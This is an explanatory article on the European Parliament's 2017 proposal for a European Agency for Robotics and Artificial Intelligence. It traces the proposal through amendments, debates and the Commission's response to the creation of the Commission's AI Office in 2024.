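# The Delvaux Report's Proposal for a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence

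## What the Parliament asked for, 2015 to 2017

The European Parliament proposed a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in 2017, but the European Union never set it up. The agency would have advised public authorities across the EU on the technical, ethical and regulatory questions that robots raise. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Parliament's centre-left group, included the idea in a draft report in May 2016, and the full Parliament adopted a more cautious version on 16 February 2017. The next step was up to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes nearly all EU laws.

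### The working group and its rapporteur

The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs deals with civil law and the ethics of new technologies. According to Delvaux's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), it decided on 20 January 2015 to form a working group on the legal side of robotics and AI, with members from its own ranks and from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. Delvaux said in *The Robot Economy* (2016), an interview on the robotics news site Robohub, that she had lobbied her colleagues for the group and became its chair. The group met about once a month and heard outside experts. It last met in Brussels on 27 September 2016, according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*.

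Delvaux was also the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through committee and plenary (the sitting of the whole Parliament). She studied classical literature, worked as a teacher until 1989 and then held several ministerial posts, including social security and education, before entering the Parliament in 2014. She told Robohub that she had known nothing about robots when she began. Much of the groundwork came from RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project on how to regulate robotics. In *A European perspective on robot law* (Weng, 2016), she described the project's results as the cornerstone of the Parliament's work.

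Her reasons were partly commercial. In an interview published by EuropaWire (2015), she pointed out that the existing EU directive on machinery covered the speed of industrial robots and some other technical parameters, but not their intelligence. She also feared that, without a European legal framework, robots from the United States and Asia would take over the European market. By January 2017, in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, she was instead stressing the need for common European principles before every member state had passed its own law. The later argument is the one that supports creating an agency, since 28 governments with no shared source of expertise are likely to write 28 different sets of rules.

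The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) has 68 numbered paragraphs and a long annex. Its main subject is who is liable when a robot that learns from experience does harm that nobody could have foreseen. Parliament asked the Commission to study compulsory insurance, compensation funds and several other solutions. The rest of the resolution covers data protection, driverless cars, drones, surgical and care robots, implants, jobs and a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, and three paragraphs deal with the proposed agency. Most of the public attention went to the suggestion that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law, and to the robot tax and basic income that appeared in earlier versions.

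### How an Article 225 request works

Parliament could not create the agency by its own vote. In most areas of EU law, the Commission proposes legislation, which Parliament and the Council, representing the national governments, then amend and adopt. Article 225 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) lets Parliament, by a majority of its component members, ask the Commission for "any appropriate proposal". If the Commission makes no proposal, it must tell Parliament why.

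"Component members" means everyone who holds a seat, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An ordinary resolution needs only a majority of the votes cast. Article 225 requests are rare, partly because of this higher threshold. *The European Parliament as legislator* (Ridley, 2021) records 19 reports under Article 225 and 572 ordinary own-initiative reports in the 2009–2014 term.

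Two agreements between the institutions add detail to the treaty text. Under the 2010 agreement, the Commission had three months to reply to an Article 225 request. If it accepted, it had to make a proposal within a year or include one in its work programme for the following year. If it refused, a 2016 agreement required it to give detailed reasons and analyse possible alternatives. The revised agreement that the European Parliament (2026) approved in March 2026 keeps both deadlines. In practice, according to a study cited by Ridley, the Commission replied to 66% of Parliament's legislative requests of both kinds between January 2017 and May 2019, and met the three-month limit in 11%. That period begins just before the robotics vote.

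### What an EU agency is

An EU agency is a body set up under EU law, separate from the Commission, with its own legal personality, management and budget. The European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020) counts 37 agencies, which employed 8,957 people in 2018; the EU Agencies Network's *Who our members are* now lists 38. Parliament and the Council adopt each agency's founding act on a proposal from the Commission. The member states and the Commission sit on its management board. Before proposing an agency, the Commission has to assess whether another arrangement would work better, such as doing the work itself or expanding an existing agency's role. But the Court of Auditors found three cases, including the Fundamental Rights Agency, in which the political decision came before both the assessment and the proposal.

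The robotics agency that Parliament had in mind was much closer to the agencies that mainly do research, collect data and advise than to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is one of the stronger agencies. EASA certifies aircraft, parts and equipment, and it approves and oversees aviation organisations. According to EASA's *What does the Agency do?*, it also drafts safety rules and carries out inspections in the member states, while national authorities license pilots and certify individual aircraft.

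### The proposed agency

Parliament gave its reason for wanting an agency in paragraph 15 of the 2017 resolution. It wanted manufacturers to be able to deploy robots anywhere in the Union, provided the machines met the required safety standards and the ethical principles in EU law. It thought the member states and the Commission would have to cooperate more closely on cross-border rules to make this possible.

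In paragraph 16, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an agency that would supply "technical, ethical and regulatory expertise" to "the relevant public actors" at EU and national level. Parliament did not define "relevant public actors", but the term must include the Commission, national ministries and national regulators. Companies and private citizens would not have been clients. The agency was meant to help public bodies respond in good time to developments in robotics, especially those that cross borders. Transport is the only sector the paragraph names.

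Paragraph 17 sets out the agency's tasks and asks for "a proper budget", without giving a figure, and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. Delvaux had been more specific about staff when she spoke to Weng, saying she wanted engineers and robotics specialists alongside lawyers and philosophers. She also hoped the agency would represent Europe in international work on standards, a role that does not appear in paragraphs 16 and 17.

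The staff's basic task was to monitor robotic applications across sectors and disciplines, so that a fault found in warehouse robots, for example, could inform the rules for hospital robots. Based on this monitoring, they would identify standards for best practice and, "where appropriate", recommend regulatory measures. They would also define new principles and address potential consumer protection issues. Parliament asked the Commission, and the agency if it was created, to report annually on the latest developments in robotics and any action needed in response.

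Parliament's proposal had large gaps. It did not specify the agency's size or seat, or how its staff would get the information from companies that they needed for monitoring. It is also unclear how far the agency's remit covered artificial intelligence, which is in its name, because paragraphs 16 and 17 otherwise mention only robotics. The resolution also required a "smart robot" to have "at least a minor physical support", so a program that decides who gets a loan would have fitted the remit poorly. Delvaux seems to have intended something wider, since she told Weng that the staff should reflect on all the questions that AI and robotics raise.

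The agency might also have kept a register. In paragraph 2, Parliament supported an EU-wide system for registering advanced robots, limited to categories where registration was "relevant and necessary". It asked the Commission to draw up the criteria and look into whether the agency should run the system. The annex gives traceability as the first purpose. In Robohub, Delvaux compared the idea to car registration and said the authorities would know what kinds of robots existed, what they did and where they were. Under the part on liability, anyone dealing with a robot covered by a compensation fund could also use the robot's registration number to look up who had paid into the fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage.

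None of this would have given the agency the power to license a robot, inspect a factory or fine anyone. Parliament attached no procedure or sanction to "addressing" consumer protection issues, so the word most naturally means giving advice. Nor did Parliament make the agency responsible for approving robots. In paragraph 4, it said that a robot should need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, accompanied by effective market surveillance (official checks on products already on sale). The "licence for designers" and "licence for users" in the annex are lists of duties and expectations, such as fitting a kill switch or not turning a robot into a weapon, rather than permits that an authority would have issued.

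### A care robot in three countries

Suppose a Danish firm builds a robot that lifts elderly people out of bed, and care homes in Denmark, Germany and Italy buy it. Under the scheme in the resolution, the Danish authorities would test and approve the robot, and Germany and Italy would accept the result. The agency would have no vote on the approval. It also wouldn't decide whether the robot could first be tried with residents. Under the annex, designers should get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before such trials.

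Suppose that homes in all three countries notice residents with dementia growing attached to the robot and becoming distressed when it is away for repair. Parliament had asked for special attention to such emotional bonds, and it held that robots could not fully replace human contact in care. The agency's staff could have compared the reports, which no single national authority would see together, and drawn up good practice for care homes. They could also have advised the Italian health ministry if it asked, suggested to the Commission that the rules needed changing, and raised the matter in the annual report to Parliament.

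If the robot then dropped a resident in Munich, the agency would have little to do. A German court would settle the compensation, and German authorities would decide whether the machine could stay on sale. Under the annex, accident investigators should have access to the robot's code, the data it worked from and its design, but the annex does not specify who would investigate. The agency's engineers might offer an opinion. They could also trace other machines of the same model if care robots were among the categories for registration and the Commission had given the agency the register. That is the only task in the scheme that would involve the agency with individual robots.

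### From the draft report to the 2017 resolution

Delvaux's draft report of 31 May 2016 is firmer on nearly every point about the agency's existence. The table compares the two versions.

| Point | Draft report, May 2016 | 2017 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an agency | No separate paragraph | New paragraph 15 on coherent cross-border rules |
| The request | "Calls for the creation" of an agency (paragraph 8) | "Asks the Commission to consider the designation" of one (paragraph 16) |
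| What it helps authorities to give | A "timely and well-informed response" | A "timely, ethical and well-informed response", in particular to cross-border challenges |
| Staff and tasks | Regulators and outside experts; monitoring, best practice, recommendations, new principles, consumer protection (paragraph 9) | The same, in almost the same words (paragraph 17) |
| Annual report | From the Commission and the agency | From the Commission, and from the agency "if created" |
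| Which robots to register | Advanced robots, on criteria from the Commission (paragraph 2) | Specific categories, "where relevant and necessary" (paragraph 2) |
| Who keeps the register | It "should be managed" by the agency (annex) | It "could be managed" by the agency "in case such an Agency is created" (annex) |
| Cost | The proposal "will not have any financial implications" (paragraph 37) | It would have some "if a new European agency is set up" (paragraph 67) |

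Members amended the text in committee, before the plenary vote, keeping the agency's tasks but making its creation uncertain. The committee's version of 27 January, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), already contains the phrase "consider the designation" and the cautious wording on the register. Its explanatory statement still refers to "the creation of a European Agency", apparently because nobody updated it.

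"Designation" is a vaguer word than "creation". It can apply to a body that already exists, so the Commission could arguably have met the request by giving the work to an existing agency. But Parliament still wanted a proper budget and staff, and paragraph 67 refers to "a new European agency", which suggests that it wanted a new body.

The change on cost corrected a plain inconsistency. In the draft report, Delvaux had asked for an agency with a proper budget but also said that the proposal would cost nothing. She might have meant only the directive on civil law, but that defence is weak, because the draft's annex had the agency running the register that the directive would introduce.

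The change from "should" to "could" in the annex looks minor, but it probably did the most damage because the European Parliament's formal request relied on the annex. In paragraph 65, Parliament invoked Article 225 to request only a directive on robots and civil law that would follow the annex's recommendations. The annex covers definitions, registration, liability, access to code and the ethical charter. It mentions the agency once, as a possible keeper of the register. Paragraphs 16 and 17, outside the annex, describe the agency's staff and tasks.

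The draft report's annex assigned the register to an agency, so the Commission would have had to provide one to follow the annex exactly. Under the adopted text, the Commission could carry out every recommendation in the annex without setting up an agency. A directive would have been an odd way to found an agency in any case, because it sets out what member states' national laws must achieve, whereas the European Court of Auditors notes that each agency has its own founding act.

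Paragraph 67 links the cost of "the requested proposal" to a new agency, which suggests that some members considered the agency part of the Article 225 request. On the stricter reading, though, paragraph 16 was only a wish in an ordinary resolution. The Commission therefore had to tell Parliament what it had done about it, but did not have to give the detailed reasons and analysis of alternatives required when it refuses an Article 225 request. How much Parliament lost by this is uncertain, since Ridley, drawing on work by Andreas Maurer and Michael Wolf, reports no clear evidence that the Commission gives Article 225 requests more weight than ordinary ones.

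## The objections and the Commission's answer, 2016 to 2019

Several members of the Parliament tried to remove the agency from Delvaux's text in October 2016, while the Legal Affairs Committee was amending her draft. They failed, but the surviving paragraphs contained only a request that the Commission consider an agency. The Commission did not propose one, and from 2018 it gave some of the work intended for the agency to a panel of outside experts.

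### The amendments of October 2016

Members tabled 384 amendments to the draft in the Legal Affairs Committee, according to Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became her country's prime minister, proposed deleting the heading "A European Agency" and both paragraphs under it (Parltrack, *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*). Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member who followed the text for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) as shadow rapporteur, proposed the same three deletions (Parltrack, *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*). Parltrack lists four other amendments to the first paragraph and three to the second. These were probably deletions too, because Parltrack gives no text for them, just as it gives none for the deletions by Kallas and Dzhambazki.

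Parltrack gives no reasons for the deletions, but the two members' other amendments suggest what they were. Kallas wanted new legislation to wait until autonomous robots were mature enough to require it, and wanted any future initiative to avoid stifling innovation. She also proposed deleting a passage on the possibility that AI would surpass human intelligence within a few decades.

Dzhambazki warned against "over-regulation at a too early stage" and against mandatory obligations for member states. He would have replaced Delvaux's request for a legislative proposal with one for an in-depth analysis of the legal questions. He also wanted the ethical framework to be "clear and strict", however, and his version of the passage that Kallas wanted to delete stated that AI might one day challenge human control if nobody monitored it closely. He asked the Commission and the member states to watch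 how robots moved from research to the market, but objected to creating a new body to do the monitoring.

Other members wanted the agency to do more. One amendment on Parltrack would have put it in charge of the register of advanced robots, another would have placed its headquarters in Greece, and a third would have added intellectual property protection to its concerns. Another proposal would have had the agency award a "transparency label" to suppliers whose products and services guaranteed data transparency. This would have changed the agency's character, because companies would have had to satisfy it to use the label. Another amendment, also on Parltrack, called for ethics committees with "special powers", perhaps as part of a European agency.

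The committee adopted neither the label nor the special powers, but it accepted that the problems linked to robots, as well as their potential, justified giving the agency a budget and staff. Kallas had more success with the register than with the agency. She had proposed limiting registration to specific subcategories of robots "where relevant and necessary", and the adopted resolution uses nearly the same words. The softer request to "consider the designation" of an agency was probably a compromise between members who wanted to delete the paragraphs and members who wanted to strengthen them. The committee adopted the whole text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as Delvaux records at the end of her report.

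### Whether existing bodies could do the work

Six other committees sent opinions on the draft, which Delvaux annexed to the final report. None of them discussed the agency. This is surprising in the case of the Internal Market Committee, whose opinion Dita Charanzová drafted, since she went on to attack the agency in the plenary debate. But several committees suggested giving particular tasks to bodies that already existed:

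- The Employment Committee asked the Commission and its agencies, in particular the EU's agency for safety and health at work, to examine how robots and AI affected mental strain.
- The Civil Liberties Committee thought that the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, could help to define ethical guidelines.
- The Transport Committee referred to existing aviation safety law for drones, and to a Commission expert group that was already preparing a plan for driverless vehicles.
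- The Internal Market Committee wanted member states to have the power to recall products and punish infringements.

Together these suggestions imply that a robotics agency would duplicate the work of other bodies, an objection nobody stated outright in the plenary debate. Its work would have overlapped with that of aviation regulators on drones, labour inspectors on factory robots and medical device authorities on surgical robots. Each already had specialists in its field and years of case files that the new agency would have lacked at the start.

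The best reply is in the Employment Committee's opinion, although that passage is not about the agency. It lists four problems that AI poses for lawmakers. Regulators may not know that a system is being developed. Its developers may work in different organisations and countries. Its parts may have been designed separately, so that nobody fully understands their combined effect until afterwards. Its workings may also be harder to follow than those of earlier technologies. All four problems can arise in medicine as easily as in transport, and an authority with expertise in vehicles or surgical instruments may know little about machines that learn.

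This is a good argument for bringing experts together, since 28 governments would otherwise compete for the same few people. It is a weaker argument for an agency, because a unit inside the Commission or a joint team from the existing agencies could have done the same. An agency would also have had its own budget and some independence from the Commission, but neither Parliament's resolution nor the speakers in plenary explained why these mattered.

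### The plenary debate

The Parliament debated the report in Strasbourg on 15 February 2017, the day before the vote. The transcript is the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017). About 40 members spoke. Only four mentioned the agency, and three of them opposed it.

Charanzová, a Czech liberal, treated the proposed agency as a burden on innovation. "We must reject attacks on robots, and a new EU agency," she told the chamber, though she gave no separate argument against the agency. She thought the report mixed science fiction with real problems such as liability. She said robotics could add more than €1 trillion to the European economy by 2025, and that the industry needed the rules of the single market to apply fully.

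The agency itself seems unlikely to have slowed anyone down, since it would only have given advice. The register might have created some paperwork for manufacturers, but Kallas's amendment had already narrowed it. Charanzová's worry makes more sense as a prediction, since a permanent body that can recommend new rules may well do so often.

Dzhambazki, speaking for the ECR group, repeated that legislation was premature and called for more study. This is a stronger objection to the directive on liability than to the agency. If lawmakers know too little to legislate, a body that monitors the technology and reports every year could help them learn. By contrast, Dario Tamburrano, an Italian member of the Eurosceptic EFDD group, argued that lawmakers should anticipate changes so that rules are not already out of date when they are adopted. He did not mention the agency, but an early-warning service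 would fit his argument.

Dzhambazki also objected to the cost. He feared that citizens in every member state would have to pay for a new robot insurance scheme, and he mentioned the agency as if it were part of that scheme, though the two were separate proposals. But he was right that someone would have to pay for the agency, and Delvaux's supporters had no cost estimate. EU agencies employed an average of about 240 people each in 2018, based on the European Court of Auditors' totals. An advisory body for robotics could have been much smaller, but without even a rough estimate, members could not judge whether its advice would be worth the money.

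He also complained that the report ignored the gap in technological progress between the centre of the EU and its periphery, and applied the same approach to all countries. The gap could equally be an argument for the agency, because a ministry in a country with few robotics companies would probably find it harder to hire its own specialists and would gain more from shared ones.

João Pimenta Lopes, a Portuguese member of the left-wing GUE/NGL group, opposed the agency on grounds of national sovereignty. He did not want "yet another agency" that would help limit each state's capacity to develop according to its own interests. Governments could have ignored the agency's advice, but the Commission would also have received it and might have turned it into EU law. Pimenta Lopes opposed any harmonisation of national laws on robotics, so redesigning the agency probably would not have changed his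 mind.

Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, was the only speaker in favour. He said the agency could give public authorities a clear view of the opportunities and challenges, and that he would like to see it in Romania. Governments often compete to host EU agencies, so this was not unusual, but it did little to answer the objections about cost and timing.

Other members made arguments that could have supported the case for the agency, but did not connect them to it. Josef Weidenholzer, an Austrian Social Democrat, said national law could no longer settle such questions and common EU action might lead the rest of the world to follow European standards. Karima Delli, a French Green, recalled that carmakers had cheated in pollution tests and asked how anyone could be sure they would not do the same in tests of self-driving cars. The risk of cheating is a reason for public authorities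 to have engineers who can check a manufacturer's claims. Marju Lauristin, an Estonian Social Democrat, said there was very little research on how technology affects society as a whole, and asked the Commission to fund more of it.

Speaking for the Civil Liberties Committee, Michał Boni, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), said that it was "not the time for strong regulation" and preferred a code of conduct and the adjustment of existing laws. But he also wanted harmonised European standards and "the possibility to register all artificial intelligence and have it monitored". Taken literally, this goes much further than the limited register in the resolution, because it would include software of every kind and would need a large staff. Boni did not say who should keep the register.

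### Personhood, basic income and the vote

Delvaux spoke at the beginning and end of the debate but did not mention the agency. She had to defend more controversial parts of her report. At least ten speakers discussed electronic personality, and at least ten discussed basic income. Arne Gericke, a German member of the ECR group, compared the report to a cheap pulp novel and asked members to support amendments against legal personality for robots. Delvaux replied that the report only asked the Commission to examine all possible legal solutions, including legal personality.

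The press had similar interests. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), a commentator regretted that most coverage of the committee vote had led with personhood, and called the code of ethical conduct the report's most important recommendation. *Ensuring people's self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence* (Reda, 2017), written on the eve of the plenary vote, drew attention to the call for a debate on employment, tax and social systems. Felix Reda, a German MEP, sat on the Legal Affairs Committee and knew the text well.

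The agency drew less attention than personhood and basic income because an advisory office was less interesting than the questions they raised about what separates people from machines and how people would live without jobs. Its low profile may have protected it. Parltrack lists 28 roll-call votes on the report, in which the Parliament records how each member voted, and none was on the three paragraphs about the agency. The closest was a vote on part of paragraph 2, about the register.

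The Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, but sources differ on the vote count. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report* gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The Parliament's own summary of the procedure gives 451, 138 and 20. One set of figures may belong to a different vote that day. Either result was enough for an Article 225 request, which needed 376 votes in a Parliament of 751 seats.

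According to EU Reporter, Delvaux blamed "the right-wing coalition of ALDE, EPP and ECR" (the liberals, the centre right and the conservatives) for refusing to consider that robots might harm the job market. She had lost the debate on work and incomes, but the text still included the proposal for an agency, and the Commission now had to decide how to respond.

### The Commission's answer

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, gave the Commission's first response during the European Parliament's debate. He welcomed the report and twice thanked members for their ideas, but he too did not mention the proposed agency.

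Most of his speech dealt with law and funding. He said that EU legislation on machinery, product safety and data protection already covered robots, and that new rules on medical devices and civil aviation were on the way. The Commission was consulting on who should be liable for autonomous systems, and evaluating whether the existing directive on defective products suited new technologies. Moedas also praised SPARC, a partnership between the Commission and the robotics industry and research community, which had €700 million of EU funding and, he said, also looked into ethical and legal questions. He said the issues in the report would need "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission could draw conclusions.

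This was a reasonable answer to the request for a directive, because the Commission had already started reviewing the existing law. But Moedas did not explain where public authorities would find the expertise to apply that law to machines that learn. He agreed that someone should closely monitor the effect of digital technology on jobs, but did not say who. SPARC could not easily provide the expertise, because the industry was one of the partners and a regulator needs advice from people with no stake in the product. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, told the chamber he was surprised at how reserved the Commission was.

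The Commission's formal reply, numbered SP(2017)310, followed in May 2017. No proposal for an agency came after it.

### The expert group as a substitute

In April 2018 the Commission published a European strategy on AI, and in June it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It also opened the European AI Alliance, an online forum where anyone could discuss AI policy and comment on the group's work. Neither the group nor the forum was an EU agency. The group's members kept their jobs, and the Commission set their mandate and provided the secretariat.

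The group took on two of the tasks that Parliament had wanted to give the agency. It defined principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which contain seven requirements, among them human oversight, transparency and accountability. Companies could choose whether to follow them. In June 2019 the group recommended policies and investments to the Commission and the member states. The Commission gave the task of monitoring to AI Watch, a project it started in its own research service at the end of 2018 to track the development and use of AI in Europe.

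The arrangement had advantages over an agency. The group produced its guidelines within ten months of its appointment, whereas an agency could not have hired anyone until its founding act was adopted. The group also covered AI in general rather than mainly robots.

But much of Parliament's plan had no equivalent. National authorities could read the guidelines, but the group's role did not include advising them on individual questions. If the Italian health ministry had wanted advice in 2019 on residents' attachment to care robots, it would still have had to find its own experts. The AI Alliance let the public comment, which Parliament had not asked of the agency, but a discussion forum was no way to compare fault reports from different countries and find what they had in common. There was also no register of advanced robots.

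## How the agency became an office inside the Commission, 2020 to 2024

In the spring of 2020, three years after the 2017 resolution, another member of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed a "European Agency for Artificial Intelligence". Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Social Democrat, included it in his draft as rapporteur for Parliament's recommendations on the ethics of AI. The name no longer mentioned robotics, and the draft gave the agency a say in how public authorities would judge AI systems, which Delvaux had never proposed.

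### The 2020 draft

García del Blanco wanted high-risk technologies to pass a conformity assessment, an official check that a product meets legal requirements. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020), the agency would have set "objective and harmonised criteria" for these assessments, and national supervisory bodies would have carried them out. A ministry could have ignored a recommendation from Delvaux's agency more easily than the criteria for a compulsory assessment. Common criteria would also have made it harder for a company whose hiring software failed in Vienna to seek approval from a more lenient authority elsewhere.

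The annex to the draft gave the agency five tasks, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The agency would supervise the application of a new EU regulation on AI ethics, issue guidance on it, coordinate the national authorities, develop a European certificate of compliance with ethical principles, and support regular exchanges with stakeholders and civil society.

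This request was firmer than Parliament's Article 225 request of 2017, which hardly mentioned the agency. García del Blanco listed the agency among the elements of the proposal he wanted under Article 225. He also asked for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and can establish an EU body. If Parliament had adopted his text, the Commission would have had to give detailed reasons for refusing an agency.

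He overstated Parliament's record. In recital L of his draft, he wrote that Parliament "continues to call for the establishment" of an agency, but in 2017 Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider designating one.

The committee discussed the draft on 12 May 2020. Agence Europe reported that the EPP, the liberals (now called Renew Europe), the ECR and the nationalist Identity and Democracy group questioned the need for a new agency. Together the four groups held about 60% of the seats in Parliament. García del Blanco offered to revise his text, but not for accounting reasons. He told his colleagues that if Parliament gave up the agency, "it should only be because there is no added value".

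### Recital L and the resolution of October 2020

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the EPP, moved to delete recital L, the heading on the agency, the paragraphs under it and all five tasks in the annex. He also wanted the text to state that the proposal had no financial implications. His other amendments, also on Parltrack, show that he accepted coordination at EU level but opposed creating a new body to do it. Under these amendments, the Commission would issue guidance and keep in touch with the national authorities, which would grant the certificates and, in cooperation with the Commission and other EU bodies, draw up a common list of high-risk technologies.

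Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, looked for a compromise. Her amendments, in Parltrack's *128 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020), would have changed recital L to suggest that Parliament assess giving the task to "an existing or new" agency or body. She named the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Ombudsman as candidates. Only ENISA seems suited to the task. The Data Protection Supervisor mainly oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU administration, so neither had much experience of inspecting companies' products.

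The committee dropped the agency and adopted the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) by 20 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. In place of the agency, the committee referred to "the Commission and/or any relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" that might be designated, and gave Melchior's three bodies as examples. It left the Commission to find "the most appropriate solution", even though the Commission was itself one of the candidates.

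The annex's list of tasks grew from five to eleven, including binding guidelines for national authorities on how to assess compliance. But each task begins with "cooperating", so it is unclear who would have been responsible for any of them. The committee also suggested a centre of expertise that would bring together academics, industry and individual experts and involve consumer organisations. This was the closest remaining equivalent to the advisory staff Delvaux had proposed, though she had wanted public authorities to have their own experts.

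The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). Parltrack's summary uses the same "and/or" wording, which the Commission could have satisfied by doing all the coordinating itself.

### What the research service estimated

García del Blanco had said that the agency should be judged on its added value. Parliament's research service published a "European added value" assessment in September 2020, a few weeks before the vote, but it covered common EU rules on AI ethics rather than an agency.

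Evas (2020), in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, compared the status quo with a uniform, highly harmonised set of EU rules and with a coordinated approach in which the EU and the member states would share responsibility. The consultancy Ecorys asked a small group of experts how EU action would affect labour demand, labour supply, demand for products, investment and productivity. It fed their answers into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how a change in one part of the economy affects the rest.

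| Estimated gain over the status quo | Uniform rules | Coordinated approach |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025 | €182 billion | €244.5 billion |
| Jobs, 2025 | 3.2 million | 4.3 million |
| GDP, 2030 | €221.8 billion (1.4%) | €294.9 billion (1.9%) |
| Jobs, 2030 | 3.3 million | 4.6 million |

These large estimates were for rules that had not yet been written. Evas acknowledged that there was no established method for such an estimate, no agreed definition of AI and very little data, and called the results "initial, indicative". The model mostly converted experts' opinions into euros, and she noted that those opinions largely explained why the coordinated approach came out ahead.

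The assessment gives no figure for what an agency would cost or what it would add to common rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Repository* (2021), a list of the service's publications on AI up to January 2021, includes no study of these questions. The closest item is a November 2019 video on whether Europe needs an ethical charter or an agency for AI.

The European Court of Auditors put the total budget of the EU's 37 agencies in 2018 at €4.0 billion, which gives a rough cost of €108 million per agency, though a few large ones pull up the average. Comparing this with the €294.9 billion would be a mistake, because the EU could have had common rules without an agency. Parliament therefore gave up the agency without the evidence its rapporteur had asked for, though he had offered no such evidence for creating it either.

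### The board and the special committee

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. National authorities would enforce it, rather than a European agency. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of those authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, would advise the Commission and help the authorities apply the rules consistently. The Commission would chair the board, convene its meetings and prepare the agenda.

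Some experts still wanted an agency. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, had published terms of reference for one in November 2020. In *A European Agency for AI* (2020), it argued that EU regulation of AI was fragmented and needed a stronger, central and independent body. The agency's tasks would include work on criteria for assessing risk, as in García del Blanco's draft, and monitoring certification schemes. In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) developed the idea from a focus group and consultations with experts, and contrasted their agency with the Commission's board. They thought the agency should also help keep the legal definition of AI up to date. Bernd Stahl had coordinated SHERPA, so the article is not independent support for its proposal.

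The idea of an agency was losing support in Parliament. Voss was now rapporteur for a special committee on AI, and in the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) he preferred a board to a new agency, which he regarded as too costly. This fitted his view of AI, which would have left a permanent agency with little to do. He wrote that the vast majority of AI systems in use were "almost or even completely risk-free", that AI could only solve tasks in narrow niches such as chess or facial recognition, and that only a very small number of uses called for regulation.

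The European Parliament (2022) adopted the special committee's resolution in May 2022, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions. It was an own-initiative resolution without an Article 225 request, so it could not oblige the Commission to justify its choice of institutions. Members now had a better way to get an EU body, by amending the AI Act itself.

### Three designs for the AI Act

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it soon became clear that a single model could write computer code, summarise medical records and draft legal letters. This kind of general-purpose AI model fitted badly into a law that sorted AI systems by their intended use. It was also awkward to supervise nationally, because one company's model might be used in thousands of products across all 27 member states.

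In its position of 14 June 2023, Parliament replaced the board with an "AI Office", an independent EU body with legal personality, its own secretariat and a seat in Brussels. Parliament avoided the word "agency", but the office would have had nearly all the features of one. The Commission, the Data Protection Supervisor, ENISA and the Fundamental Rights Agency would have had seats on its management board, but only the representatives of the national authorities would have had votes.

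The national governments in the Council, by contrast, had kept the board in December 2022 but moved its chair from the Commission to a member state. On 9 December 2023, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to give the name "AI Office", taken from Parliament's text, to a part of the Commission. They also kept a separate board of member-state representatives, now called the AI Board.

The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024. According to *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*, a page by the Brussels lobbyists' association AALEP, the office is part of the administrative structure of the Commission's digital department. Any reference to the AI Office in the AI Act is legally a reference to the Commission.

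| | Board, Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Office, Parliament's position, 2023 | AI Office, as created in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | No | Yes | No, part of the Commission |
| Who is in charge | The Commission chairs; national authorities are members | A management board on which only national authorities vote | The Commission |
| Main work | Advice and shared practice | Advice, mediation between authorities, coordination of joint investigations | Supervision of general-purpose models and help in applying the Act |
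| Role towards makers of general-purpose models | None specified | Monitoring and regular dialogue | Requests for information, evaluations and investigations |
| Who can fine those companies | National authorities, if the Act applied to them | National authorities | The Commission |

If an American company refused to hand over its safety tests for a general-purpose model, the board proposed in 2021 could have discussed the matter and issued an opinion. The office Parliament proposed could have raised it with the company and coordinated an investigation by national authorities, such as the Irish and French ones, but one of them would have had to impose the fine. Under the final law, the AI Office can demand the documents and the Commission can fine the company. The AI Office is more powerful than the independent body Parliament wanted, but it is part of the Commission.

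### How much power an agency may have

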